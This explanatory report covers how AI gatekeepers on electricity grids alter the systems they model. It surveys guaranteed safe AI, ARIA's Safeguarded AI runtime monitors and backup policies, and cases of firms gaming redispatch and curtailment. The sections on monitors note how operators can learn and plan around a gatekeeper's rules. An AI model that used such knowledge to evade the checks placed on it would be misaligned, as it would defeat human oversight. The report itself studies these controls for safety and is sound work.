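# Reflexivity in AI gatekeepers: when approvals, refusals and curtailments change the system being modelled

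## AI gatekeepers and the systems that respond to them

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that approves, refuses or limits the actions of other systems or firms, using a model of what it protects and a stated safety requirement. On an electricity network, it might decide whether a battery may charge in the next half hour, whether a data centre may draw its full load, or how far a wind farm must cut its output to keep a line within its rating. An order to generate or consume less than planned is a *curtailment*. The firms that run the plants, batteries and data centres are the *operators*, and the body that runs the whole grid is the *system operator*, which in Great Britain is the National Energy System Operator (NESO).

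An AI gatekeeper that relies on a model of a system also changes that system through its decisions. In an electricity network, curtailments and refusals shift loads and prices, and firms notice which requests are approved and plan accordingly. Eventually the gatekeeper may be relying on a model of how the network behaved before it had a gatekeeper. *Reflexivity* means that a system's behaviour depends on the policy or the forecasts of the gatekeeper that models it. A *policy* here is the rule the gatekeeper uses to turn observations into decisions. The effects are best documented in electricity, but the definition also applies to other systems, and one of the clearest illustrations comes from self-driving cars.

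### Guaranteed safe AI

The case for gatekeepers is part of a research agenda called guaranteed safe AI. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testers can find unsafe behaviour in an AI system, but learn rather little when they find none. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They want AI in critical settings to meet the standard that engineers already apply to aircraft and nuclear plants, and they cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

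What they propose instead of testing alone is a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it, including the consequences of a given decision. It has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Some unknowns, such as tomorrow's cloud cover, can be assigned probabilities. For others, perhaps including the behaviour of a type of plant that has never run on the network, nobody can defend a probability, so the model can only include a range of possibilities. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty.

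The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. It often limits the probability of harm, for instance by requiring that the chance of a line exceeding its rating in any given year stay below one in ten thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues want society, rather than the developer, to set these limits, ideally by collective deliberation.

The *verifier* checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. At best, it produces a formal proof that the system will meet the specification on every input. It may instead produce a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value with more computing time.

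A gatekeeper is proved safe only "according to the world model", so if the modellers have left out something that matters, the line can still overload even when the proof is flawless. The definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore requires the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the safety specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively, which means allowing for more behaviour than will really occur. For example, a modeller who cannot predict when a factory will switch on can assume that it might do so at any moment. A proof that holds under this assumption holds whenever the factory actually switches on. The drawback is that the gatekeeper will then hold back capacity for events that never happen.

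Read literally, "all potential future effects" includes the gatekeeper's effect on the plans of everyone who deals with it, so the framework covers reflexivity in principle. But the definition sets a standard without explaining how to meet it. Someone still has to specify how firms will respond to a gatekeeper that does not exist yet, or bound that response with an explicit assumption. A model has *closure* if everything relevant is either included or bounded in this way, which is much harder to achieve than to require.

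### The Safeguarded AI programme

The best-known attempt to build such a system is a programme of the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was also the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis that launched the programme, describes the gatekeeper as a specialised AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent and to keep the agent within agreed limits.

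Building a gatekeeper would require AI systems, adapted from the most capable general models of the day, to do three jobs. Some would help human experts write the world model and the specifications, which teams of people would then audit because every later guarantee depends on them. Others would search for proofs and produce a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a simple, trusted program can check, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The third job is to use training to turn a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify and that does the actual work, such as deciding which power stations run.

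Dalrymple added two safeguards for use after deployment. A *runtime monitor* compares incoming data with the world model, especially the propositions on which the safety proof relies, to detect when the real environment has drifted from the modelled one. A *backup policy* takes over when the verifier can no longer confirm that the main policy is safe. It performs worse, but its guarantee holds in more situations. On a grid, the backup might hold all flexible load at a fixed low level until the problem is resolved.

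Both safeguards help with reflexivity, but only partly. If firms change their behaviour in response to the gatekeeper, the data will eventually stop matching the model and the monitor should raise an alarm. By then, the gatekeeper will have been acting on an inaccurate model for some time. The backup is itself a policy, so operators who work out when it takes over can plan around that too.

ARIA's gatekeeper guards one AI agent, which has no business interests of its own, whereas a gatekeeper that rules on requests from many firms deals with parties that do. This difference is limited, because an AI agent that dispatches power plants sends its instructions to firms, so their behaviour belongs in the world model too. Dalrymple asked for models that connect across fields, and one example was a lockdown that changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. The thesis also proposed measuring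 harm against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, but that baseline becomes hard to determine once the gatekeeper's presence alone changes what firms do.

From the start, Dalrymple's list of possible applications included electricity uses such as real-time dispatch (deciding minute by minute which plants and batteries run), demand forecasting and network planning. The aim was to finish with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

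The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would probably arrive without its help. ARIA stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed; Dalrymple had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win. The agency would focus on the mathematical toolkit and extend it from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration of the toolkit's value was a formally verified firewall to protect connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now run over the open internet.

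In May 2026 Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist and by then its director, fully rewrote the thesis. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* puts the sum moved from machine learning to tooling at £18 million and gives a second reason for the change. The original hope was for an international consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann judges that such a consensus has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first focus.

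Although the strategy has ended, Ammann still describes the same architecture for physical systems: a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of the three together. An appendix still lists energy-system dispatch, forecasting and grid modelling alongside several dozen other example applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### What AI does on the grid today

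Electricity networks do not yet run under AI gatekeepers of this kind. In the first half of 2026, Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, studied how networks use AI through two surveys with about 80 responses and more than 40 conversations with experts. In the *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026) reported that AI was used in forecasting, maintenance, planning and some grid operation, and described its use as "partial rather than systemic". Yu also looked ahead to a grid that runs certain functions automatically within set safety limits, and to one that operators manage using probabilities instead of fixed rules. According to Yu, neither is mature or commonplace anywhere in the world.

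The most solid British example is a solar forecasting tool called Quartz Solar. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* explains that the tool combines satellite images and weather data to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead, and that the control room uses it to decide how much generation to hold in reserve. Its developer, Open Climate Fix, reports in *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* that the tool has halved large errors, and puts the saving at £30 million a year.

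Clouds do not respond to solar forecasts, though the owners of solar panels may respond to prices. Flexible demand can respond to forecasts, however, and AI is increasingly being applied to demand. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) lists managing electric vehicle charging among AI's present uses, and notes that the number of instructions NESO issued to balance the system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. It also describes a deliberately ambitious scenario, which is not offered as a prediction, in which one AI system clears a congested line by curtailing generation, shifting demand and adjusting prices in a single optimisation. Such a system would in effect be a gatekeeper, and would influence most of the quantities it had to predict.

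Yu's final review came out in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), Yu recommends using ongoing assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and grid planning by 2036. That could cost less than preparing for fixed worst cases. It would also make reflexivity more pressing, because the grid's margin would then depend on probabilities that firms can shift. A margin sized for the worst case can absorb some change in how firms behave.

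Tests in isolation will not reveal such shifts. Ofgem, the energy regulator, plans a twelve-month pilot in which companies can try out AI tools, starting in late autumn 2026. *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) specifies a test environment separate from live systems, with no effect on real consumers, and says that taking part brings no regulatory approval. The separation is sensible for safety, but a tool that affects nobody provokes no response, so any reaction by firms or households has to come from a simulation written beforehand.

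### Three effects, and a line with ten flexible sites

A small example helps to keep apart the different ways in which a gatekeeper changes its system. Suppose that a line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Homes and businesses beyond it draw 70 MW of firm load, meaning load that nobody can move or switch off. Ten flexible sites also depend on the line. Each draws 5 MW when it runs and nothing when it does not, and each decides hour by hour. If *n* sites run, the load in megawatts is

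70 + 5*n*.

Six sites bring the line to its limit of 100 MW, and all ten would overload it by 20 MW. The gatekeeper publishes a load forecast before each hour, and the sites decide after seeing it.

**The physical effect of one decision.** If the gatekeeper orders one running site to stop, the line carries 5 MW less. It makes no difference whether anyone understands why. Ordinary feedback control already models this effect: the designer of a thermostat knows that the heater warms the room, and the thermostat keeps measuring the temperature and correcting. In the usual notation, the next state of the system is

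*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*),

where *x* is the present state, *u* the controller's decision and *w* the disturbances from outside, such as a cold evening. The decision is in the equation, so nothing has gone missing. What the standard method does assume is that *f*, and the probabilities of the various disturbances *w*, stay the same whichever rule the controller uses to choose *u*.

**The effect of a known policy.** That assumption fails when the disturbances include the choices of people who have learned the rule. Suppose the gatekeeper deals with overloads by stopping whichever sites started last. Operators will learn this from the published rule or from a few weeks of curtailments, and each then has a reason to start early, even in hours when it has little use for the power. The gatekeeper's records of when sites like to start are now out of date because its own rule has changed the pattern.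 In the notation above, the probabilities of *w* depend on the policy. A rule may even change operators' plans so much that the gatekeeper never has to apply it, and a modeller who studied only actual curtailments would conclude that the rule had no influence.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of this involving autonomous cars. If a car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its makers may infer that it will probably fail less than once per million miles in the same conditions. But human drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to autonomous cars, presumably because they learn that the cars give way. The inference would then no longer hold, even though the car and the roads had not changed. This happens only after drivers have seen the cars brake often enough to know what to expect.

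The authors use the example to argue against treating test mileage as evidence of safety. They add that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations, so engineers should assume the conditions of use will shift. They take this as a reason to move from testing to models. It is a fair argument, but the same difficulty applies to models. A world model whose human drivers behave as drivers did in the first month of the trial has the same flaw as the million test miles, and so does a proof based on it.

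**The effect of a published forecast.** The gatekeeper can change the load by publishing a forecast, even when it makes no decision. Suppose each of ten sites runs if the forecast is below 100 MW and stays off if it is above, because a site that has to stop halfway through a job loses money. The gatekeeper expects all ten to run and publishes a forecast of 120 MW. All ten stay off, and the load is 70 MW. The next hour, the gatekeeper publishes 70 MW to match the load it just saw. All ten run, and the load is 20 MW over the line's limit. Each forecast would have been right if the sites had not seen it. Something similar happens in the UK government's scenario, where hundreds of automated agents cause a local price anomaly by responding to the same signal at once.

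A gatekeeper could avoid the forecast effect by not disclosing its forecasts, but operators would then have to guess. It could not hide its policy in the same way, because every approval and refusal reveals part of it. A single decision can have all three effects. Refusing a site permission to run takes 5 MW off the line, reveals part of the gatekeeper's rule to the operator, and suggests that the gatekeeper forecasts a busy hour.

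Reflexivity refers to the policy effect and the forecast effect. The strength of each depends on how the sites respond, which the capacities and loads in the example do not determine. Ten identical sites with a sharp threshold are an extreme case. Some operators might tolerate more risk than others, watch the price and ignore the forecast, or run regardless because they have a contract to fulfil. Whether the gatekeeper can publish any forecast that comes true depends on the mix of these responses.

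## How decisions change prices, loads and operator behaviour

A gatekeeper's decision can alter a network within seconds, by changing voltages and currents, or over years, by changing what firms apply to build. The decisions in the cases below came from system operators, markets and fixed rules rather than AI gatekeepers. The cases are still relevant to AI gatekeepers because a power line or a trading firm responds to an order in much the same way regardless of where it comes from.

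### Voltage on the Iberian grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, convened a 49-member expert panel from system operators and regulators to investigate. The panel examined the half hour before the collapse, when the Spanish and French system operators had twice intervened to reduce oscillations, which are rhythmic swings of power between parts of the grid. The interventions reduced the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

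The first oscillation ran from 12:03 to 12:08 and mostly affected the Iberian Peninsula. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower, well-known pattern in which large areas of the European grid swing against each other. According to the panel's factual findings in ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the operators followed an agreed protocol. They switched on more lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. Maio, in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, puts the export cuts at 800 MW during the first oscillation and 500 MW during the second.

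This raised voltages because of reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Voltage rises when a network has too much of it. Every power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. As Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*, the amount a line produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage, and a lightly loaded one raises it.

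A line carrying a current *I* produces *c* units of reactive power and absorbs *kI*². If the system operator reconnects an identical line beside it, each carries *I*/2. Together they absorb half as much reactive power, 2*k*(*I*/2)² = *kI*²/2, and produce twice as much, 2*c*. Both changes push the voltage up. According to Bialek, the Spanish operator reconnected ten 400 kV lines, and then the export cuts reduced the current on lines across the country. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltages had dipped during the oscillations.

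ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) confirms that the measures damped the oscillations while "naturally leading to voltage increase", although voltages stayed within the operational range. The measures also lowered line loading, which the panel lists among the factors behind the blackout.

About ten minutes after the second oscillation ended, voltages began to climb quickly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just when more absorption was needed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed by 928 MW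 across several provinces. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

Bialek assigns a large share of the blame to the measures against the oscillations, naming overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause. The panel is more cautious. It found no single root cause, and the factors it lists include conventional plants that gave less voltage support than the rules required and protection settings that disconnected plants too early. The timing supports the panel's view. Voltages had settled below 420 kV by 12:32, so the measures seem to have used up part of the safety margin without starting the cascade. That margin still mattered, because the panel's simulations show that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt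 reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

The automatic defences then ran into a similar problem. As frequency fell, both countries' systems disconnected customers, which is the standard remedy for a shortage of generation. Those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, and Bialek argues that cutting them off raised the voltage again and caused more plants to trip. The panel found that the defences activated as designed. Their designers had prepared mainly for falling frequency, and this was the first European blackout caused by cascading overvoltage.

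A gatekeeper whose model covered oscillations and power flows but not voltage would have approved all three measures, and the measures would have had the predicted effects. The side effect was purely physical, so ordinary control theory can handle it if the model tracks voltage. Refusing the measures would not have been safe either, because an oscillation left to grow can itself break up a grid.

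### Demand that comes back later

Curtailment often postpones consumption instead of removing it. In the earlier example of a 100 MW line with ten flexible sites, suppose eight sites are due to run at five o'clock. That would bring the load to 110 MW, so the gatekeeper delays two of them until six. Six of the other sites already have work planned for that hour. With the two delayed sites, eight would run at six o'clock, and the load would again be 110 MW.

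A forecast based on ordinary loads at six o'clock would have been 100 MW, missing the 10 MW that the gatekeeper added by postponing sites an hour earlier. The gatekeeper can keep postponing two sites each hour until it reaches an hour for which only four sites have plans. If no such hour comes before the sites' deadlines, the curtailments will only have delayed the problem.

How much of the curtailed demand returns later depends on what the power was for. An electric car still needs its charge by morning, but people don't use extra lighting later to make up for an hour without it. Data centres may soon be among the largest flexible loads, but the evidence on them is mostly about the cut itself rather than what happens to demand afterwards. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* describes a trial in December 2025 in which software managed the power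 use of 96 Nvidia processors at a London data centre. Over five days, the trial partners sent more than 200 simulated grid events. The site cut its demand by up to 40%, followed some requests for as long as ten hours, and in one test shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds, while its computing jobs kept running.

These are impressive figures for a network in trouble, but to plan the following hours a gatekeeper would also need the load after each event, which Electrical Review does not give. Jobs slowed for ten hours presumably finish later, which could raise the site's power use afterwards, depending on how busy it would otherwise have been. With only 96 processors, the trial was too small to affect prices or provoke a response from other sites.

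### Cars that chase the cheapest hour

Prices can synchronise loads without anyone issuing an order. If electric cars charge whenever power is cheapest and every owner sees the same price, thousands of cars may start charging at once in the middle of the night. The evening peak shrinks, but a new and sometimes larger peak, which engineers call a rebound peak, appears in the cheap hour.

Most research on rebound peaks has assumed that the cars do not affect the price they respond to. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) found 38 simulation studies of the effect on local grids, 34 of which used prices fixed in advance. That is reasonable for one car, but when millions of cars charge in the same hour, the added demand raises that hour's price and makes other hours more attractive. Hirth therefore simulated the same cars twice, once with fixed prices and once with prices that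 respond to charging.

The model follows 100 German households on one local grid, hour by hour through 2025. Half have solar panels, and 20 have electric cars that charge without regard to price. Hirth then adds a car operated to minimise its owner's electricity bill to as many as 50 more households. These cars have 60 kWh batteries, charge at up to 11 kW, and can sell power back to the grid, but their batteries must be at least 80% full at every departure.

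In the version with responsive prices, the price in each hour is

*p* = *aR*³ + *ε*,

where *R* is the national demand left over after wind, solar, storage and the cars have done their part. The constant *a* comes from German prices in 2025, and *ε* collects whatever the formula fails to explain. To link the local cars to the national price, Hirth assumes 190,000 identical local grids, which makes 9.5 million price-responsive cars with a combined charging power of 105 GW. The solution is a set of prices and charging plans that agree with each other: the plans produce those prices, and at those prices no owner would gain by charging differently.

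Hirth measures the peak as the average load in the busiest 1% of hours and adjusts it for the extra electricity the cars consume, which is about 18% at the highest adoption level. An increase in this adjusted peak therefore means that the peak has grown faster than consumption.

| With 50 price-responsive cars per 100 households | Prices fixed in advance | Prices respond to charging |
|---|---|---|
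| Change in peak drawn from the grid | +260% | +5% |
| Change in peak fed into the grid | +115% | −6% |

The grid's peak was initially 143 kW. Without the adjustment for consumption, the new peak is roughly 600 kW with fixed prices and a little under 180 kW with responsive prices. A transformer could often handle the lower peak, but the higher one would require a replacement.

When prices respond to demand, charging electric cars raises the price of the cheapest hours until they cost about the same as the hours around them, so the cars charge more slowly over more hours. The gap between cheap and expensive hours also narrows, which makes it less profitable to buy power and sell it back. Each car's timing then depends more on when its owner drives and whether the house has solar panels, both of which differ from house to house.

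The fixed-price models wrongly left out a response that would have helped, so a gatekeeper relying on one would refuse a great deal of harmless charging. Leaving out feedback can make a model too cautious or too optimistic, and nobody can tell which without working out the response.

The relief depends on the price responding to the same cars that load the line. Germany has one national wholesale price, but transformers overload on individual streets. When Hirth assumed that only a quarter of local grids had so many cars, the peak on those grids rose by about three quarters even with responsive prices. If the early adopters were all on a single street, their charging would hardly move the national price, and the fixed-price result would be right. A gatekeeper that protects one neighbourhood therefore cannot rely on the national market to spread the load.

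Wind and solar power also weaken the effect because they reduce leftover demand, *R*. The slope of *aR*³ is 3*aR*², so when *R* is small, as on a windy night, extra charging barely raises the price and there is little incentive to spread the charging out. Hirth still found that responsive prices removed more than four fifths of the increase in every renewable scenario.

Earlier studies with responsive prices agree on the direction of the effect but differ on its size. Lilienkamp and colleagues, whose model Hirth reviews, simulated 15 million cars and found that the national charging peak was 75% higher with fixed prices than with responsive ones. Even with responsive prices, charging added up to 40 GW in single hours, and grid limits forced curtailment of up to 7.8 GW. Five of the six empirical studies in Hirth's review found a new peak, but most of them concerned tariffs with preset cheap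 periods, and too few people owned electric cars at the time to affect the wholesale price much.

Hirth's main assumption is that the retailers who buy power for the cars correctly predict how all the cars together will respond, though Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. If retailers bid as though the cars were absent, the cheap hour stays cheap until the cars arrive. The calculation finds a consistent set of prices, but a real market that adjusts day by day might overshoot and swing between hours instead of settling at those prices.

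### Firms that create the congestion they relieve

Car owners in Hirth's model respond to a price they take as given. Power companies can also plan around the measures a system operator will take to deal with congestion. The best-known form is the increase-decrease game, or *inc-dec*.

Inc-dec arises where a market does not account for the limits of its network. In much of Europe, electricity trades at one price across a large zone, as though power could flow anywhere within it. When the resulting schedules would overload a line, the system operator corrects them by *redispatch*, telling plants on the side with too much power to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more. Inc-dec occurs when redispatch is a second market in which firms name their own prices, rather than a compulsory service with payments based on the operator's estimate of each plant's costs.

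Suppose that a line from north to south can carry 100 MW, but the market has scheduled 120 MW, so the system operator must move 20 MW of production from north to south. Power costs £50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) throughout the zone. In the redispatch market, northern plants pay £30 for each MWh they don't produce, since stopping saves them fuel, and southern plants receive £80 for each extra MWh they produce.

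A northern firm has a 10 MW plant that costs £60 per MWh to run, so it would lose money by generating for a market that pays £50. Because it expects congestion, it sells 10 MW at £50 anyway, then pays £30 per MWh to be released from its obligation to generate. It keeps £20 per MWh for producing nothing. A southern firm with a 10 MW plant that costs £40 per MWh to run holds it back from the £50 market and waits for a price of £80.

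The schedule now has 10 MW more in the north and 10 MW less in the south, so 130 MW would flow over the line and the system operator must move 30 MW of generation from north to south. After redispatch, the same plants run as before. The extra 10 MW of congestion existed only in the schedule, but relieving it costs £80 − £30 = £50 per MWh, or £500 an hour, of which the northern firm receives £200 and the southern firm £300.

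In *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, Hirth and Schlecht (2020) solved a game-theoretic model of a redispatch market and found that firms can profit from gaming it even under perfect competition, when no firm can affect the price by itself. The same electricity has a zonal price and a local price, and any firm that can predict the difference can trade on it. Breaking up dominant companies would therefore not help. Hirth and Schlecht add that these profits reward investment in the wrong places, since a plant behind a congested line earns money for being told to stop generating.

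This kind of gaming has also occurred in a real market. Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming* describes how California introduced a market with two zones in the late 1990s and relieved congestion within each zone by paying firms. Enron and others gamed this arrangement. Regulators concluded as early as 1999 that the approach was flawed, and the gaming contributed to the crisis of 2000–01, when the state suffered blackouts. California moved to separate prices for each point on the network in 2009.

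Uncertainty about congestion limits the game somewhat. If the line is not congested, the northern firm must run a plant that costs £60 per MWh for a price of £50, and loses £10 per MWh. If the line is congested, the firm gains £20, so the bet is profitable on average only if the chance of congestion is above one in three. For a line that overloads on most windy days, the chance on a windy day is well above that. *Local Flexibility Market* (Cramton, 2022) proposes continuous trading during the day, which aims to mitigate the problem while still letting firms offer flexibility at a price.

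Paying by estimated cost removes the northern firm's profit, because a plant that would have lost money by running has no lost earnings to recover. Most European system operators use this method for power stations. It works badly for batteries, factories and data centres, because only their owners know what an hour of power is worth to them, and that value may change from day to day. An AI gatekeeper would have to judge requests from these same owners.

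Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism* that paying firms to be available, whether or not the system operator calls on them, can fail too. Suppose an area has surplus power and the system operator pays consumers to stand ready to use more. A factory that would have bought power anyway now has a reason to join the scheme and buy nothing in the ordinary market, which adds to the surplus. The system operator then asks the factory to use the power it already wanted, and the factory collects the payment as well.

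Under some assumptions the scheme relieves exactly as much congestion as it causes. If the system operator calls on the factory only eight times in ten, the scheme adds 10 MW of surplus for every 8 MW it removes on average. Ehrhart and colleagues tried three variations, but none solved the underlying problem that the system operator cannot tell whether a factory changed its plans to help or to be paid. The records a gatekeeper learns from would show a growing number of helpful sites and a growing need for them.

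### Curtailment payments in Great Britain

Britain faced this problem at the boundary between Scotland and England, where Scottish wind farms often produce more than the lines south can carry. In 2012 the regulator introduced the Transmission Constraint Licence Condition, which forbids generators from making excessive profits from the prices they charge to reduce output when lines are full.

In 2024 Beatrice Offshore Windfarm Limited, which owns an 84-turbine wind farm off north-east Scotland, admitted breaching a condition of its generation licence. Ofgem (2024) announced that the company would pay £33.14 million. When the system operator turns a wind farm down, the owner can still sell the power as if the turbines were generating. Beatrice also avoided payments it would otherwise have owed under its government contract. It should have lowered its price for turning down to reflect that saving,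 and Ofgem concluded that it had not done so properly. The company said the breach was inadvertent. This was the fifth such case since the start of 2023, and the five companies paid about £78 million in total.

The case differs from inc-dec because Beatrice's error was in its pricing, and nothing in Ofgem's findings suggests that it scheduled output to create congestion. The case also depended on location. Only a few plants sit behind a given bottleneck, so the system operator has few alternatives when one of them charges too much.

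A wind farm can also increase its curtailment payments by forecasting too much output, because the payments depend on its own forecast of what it would have generated. If it forecasts 100 MW when the wind would have given 90, and then shuts down completely, it receives payment for 10 MW it could not have generated. The system operator also believes it has taken 100 MW off the line when it has taken off only 90, so the error affects safety as well as cost.

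Bloomberg compared wind farms' daily forecasts with what they produced when nobody was curtailing them. Utility Week reported that 40 of 121 wind farms overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%. Beatrice overstated its output by between 6% and 10% from September 2021 to July 2022, according to Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules*, although Ofgem's case concerned only its prices. Dorenell, another Scottish wind farm that settled with Ofgem over its pricing, overstated its output by about 26% over five and a half years, according to Energy Voice.

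An average error does not prove intent, because it could come from a poor weather model or from an owner who never had a reason to fix it. But honest mistakes should be too high in some cases and too low in others, and a bias of 20% across years of records is hard to attribute to chance. Bloomberg could detect the bias only because the wind farms sometimes ran without being curtailed. A site that the gatekeeper curtailed every time would leave no record of what it could have produced.

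### Connection queues

The slowest responses come from decisions about who may connect to the grid. A developer that wants to build a solar farm or a data centre applies to the company that runs the network, whose engineers study what new equipment the project would require. They usually assume that the projects ahead of it in the queue will be built. When one of those withdraws, the study's power flows and the developer's bill for new equipment are both wrong.

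A grid connection study can cause projects to withdraw. Suppose four projects need the same £40 million substation and share its cost equally. The most they can afford is £9 million, £12 million, £18 million and £30 million. The first study assigns each project £10 million, and the first project drops out. A new study divides the cost by three, giving £13.3 million each, and the second leaves. The remaining two would owe £20 million each, which is too much for the third, and the last cannot pay £40 million alone. Each study was correct for the queue that existed when it began, but after four studies all four projects have withdrawn, although together they could have afforded £69 million.

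Developers withdraw most of the projects in real grid connection queues. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks US applications, counted about 2,300 GW of generation and storage waiting at the end of 2024, well above the total capacity of the country's operating power plants. Of the capacity proposed in applications between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was operating by then, and developers had withdrawn 77%. Some withdrawals are responses to connection studies, but projects also fail for lack of planning permission or finance. Many developers also file several applications to find out which site is cheapest to connect, and plan from the start to abandon the rest.

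The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission tried to break the cycle in July 2023 with Order No. 2023. Network companies now study projects in groups instead of one at a time, and developers must pay larger deposits and show that they control their sites. A developer whose withdrawal raises costs or causes delays for others can owe a penalty. The penalty starts at twice the developer's study costs and rises to 20% of its share of network upgrade costs once it has signed a connection agreement. These rules discourage speculative applications and late exits, but a withdrawal can still change costs for the other projects in the group and force engineers to study them again.

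Britain has gone further in choosing between projects. Its grid connection queue had passed 700 GW, around four times what the country was expected to need by 2030. In April 2025 Ofgem approved new rules that favour projects that are ready to build and fit the government's plans for the energy system, and in December 2025 NESO began telling developers the outcome for their projects. A place in the queue no longer depends mainly on applying early, so developers now have a reason to appear ready instead. The reform's value will depend on how hard it is to fake evidence of readiness.

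Data centres may soon be able to get faster or larger grid connections by agreeing to reduce demand on request. The partners in the London trial are sharing their results with regulators and policymakers, who could offer these terms. Doing so would reward useful behaviour, but it would also give sites a reason to apply for more power than they need and offer the surplus as flexibility.

### Requests that grow while need stays the same

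A shortage and a simple sharing rule are enough to cause over-requesting, even without fraud or coordination. Suppose ten sites each need 5 MW, or 50 MW in all, but only 30 MW is available, and the gatekeeper divides it in proportion to what each site requests.

In the first round, the operators of ten sites each request the 5 MW they need. The gatekeeper can approve only 60% of the total, so each site receives 3 MW. The operators expect the same percentage in the second round, so each requests 5 ÷ 0.6 = 8.3 MW.

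| Round | Request per site (MW) | Total requests (MW) | Share approved | Each site receives (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 50 | 60% | 3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 83 | 36% | 3 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 139 | 22% | 3 |
| 4 | 23.1 | 231 | 13% | 3 |

Requests grow by a factor of 5/3 each round, which is the total need divided by the available power (50 ÷ 30). By the sixth round the sites together request about 640 MW, though they still need only 50 MW and receive 30 MW. If there had been enough power for every site, the gatekeeper would have approved every request in full and the requests would not have grown.

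The sites are wrong to treat the approval rate as fixed, since their own requests push it down. But a site that asks only for what it needs gets less than one that inflates its request. If nine sites ask for 5 MW each and the tenth asks for 9 MW, the tenth gets the full 5 MW it needs and the others get 2.8 MW each. Real sites would stop inflating their requests at some point, perhaps because of a deposit or because a 200 MW request from a small warehouse would attract attention. Until then, a gatekeeper that forecasts demand from requests would predict growth of two thirds every round, and might recommend new lines to serve it.

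A different sharing rule removes the incentive to overstate demand. The gatekeeper could divide the 30 MW equally, give no site more than it asks for, and split anything left over among the rest. Each of the ten sites would then receive 3 MW whether it asked for 5 MW or 50, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating. Because the rule allots shares by applicant, though, a firm could get two shares by registering its site as two separate companies.

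## What the gatekeeper's model must contain

A forecaster who treated the inflated requests from the ten sites as real demand would expect demand to keep growing, but one who included the sharing rule in the model would not. The two disagree about which quantities to treat as inputs and which to derive within the model.

This choice determines whether the model has closure, meaning it includes or explicitly bounds everything relevant. Economics and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems) each have a version of this idea, and a gatekeeper needs something from both.

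### Closure in economics and in verification

To model a whole economy, economists write equations for many markets and solve them together. A variable is *endogenous* if the equations determine its value and *exogenous* if the modeller fixes it in advance. *Core Concept*, a short lesson on such models, defines closure as the modeller's choice of which variables are endogenous and which are exogenous. Many models fix the supply of labour and let wages adjust until employers want that much labour. For a country with high unemployment, the modeller might instead fix the wage and let employment adjust. The number of unknowns must equal the number of equations, so a modeller who frees one variable must fix another. The textbook chapter *Macro Closure* adds that modellers can in principle draw the boundary between the two kinds of variable wherever it suits the purpose of the analysis.

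In *Module checking*, Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper call a system closed if its state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour also depends on its interaction with the environment. A gatekeeper is open because it acts on requests from outside. Verification tools that explore every possible run of a program need a closed system, so someone must first supply a model of the environment.

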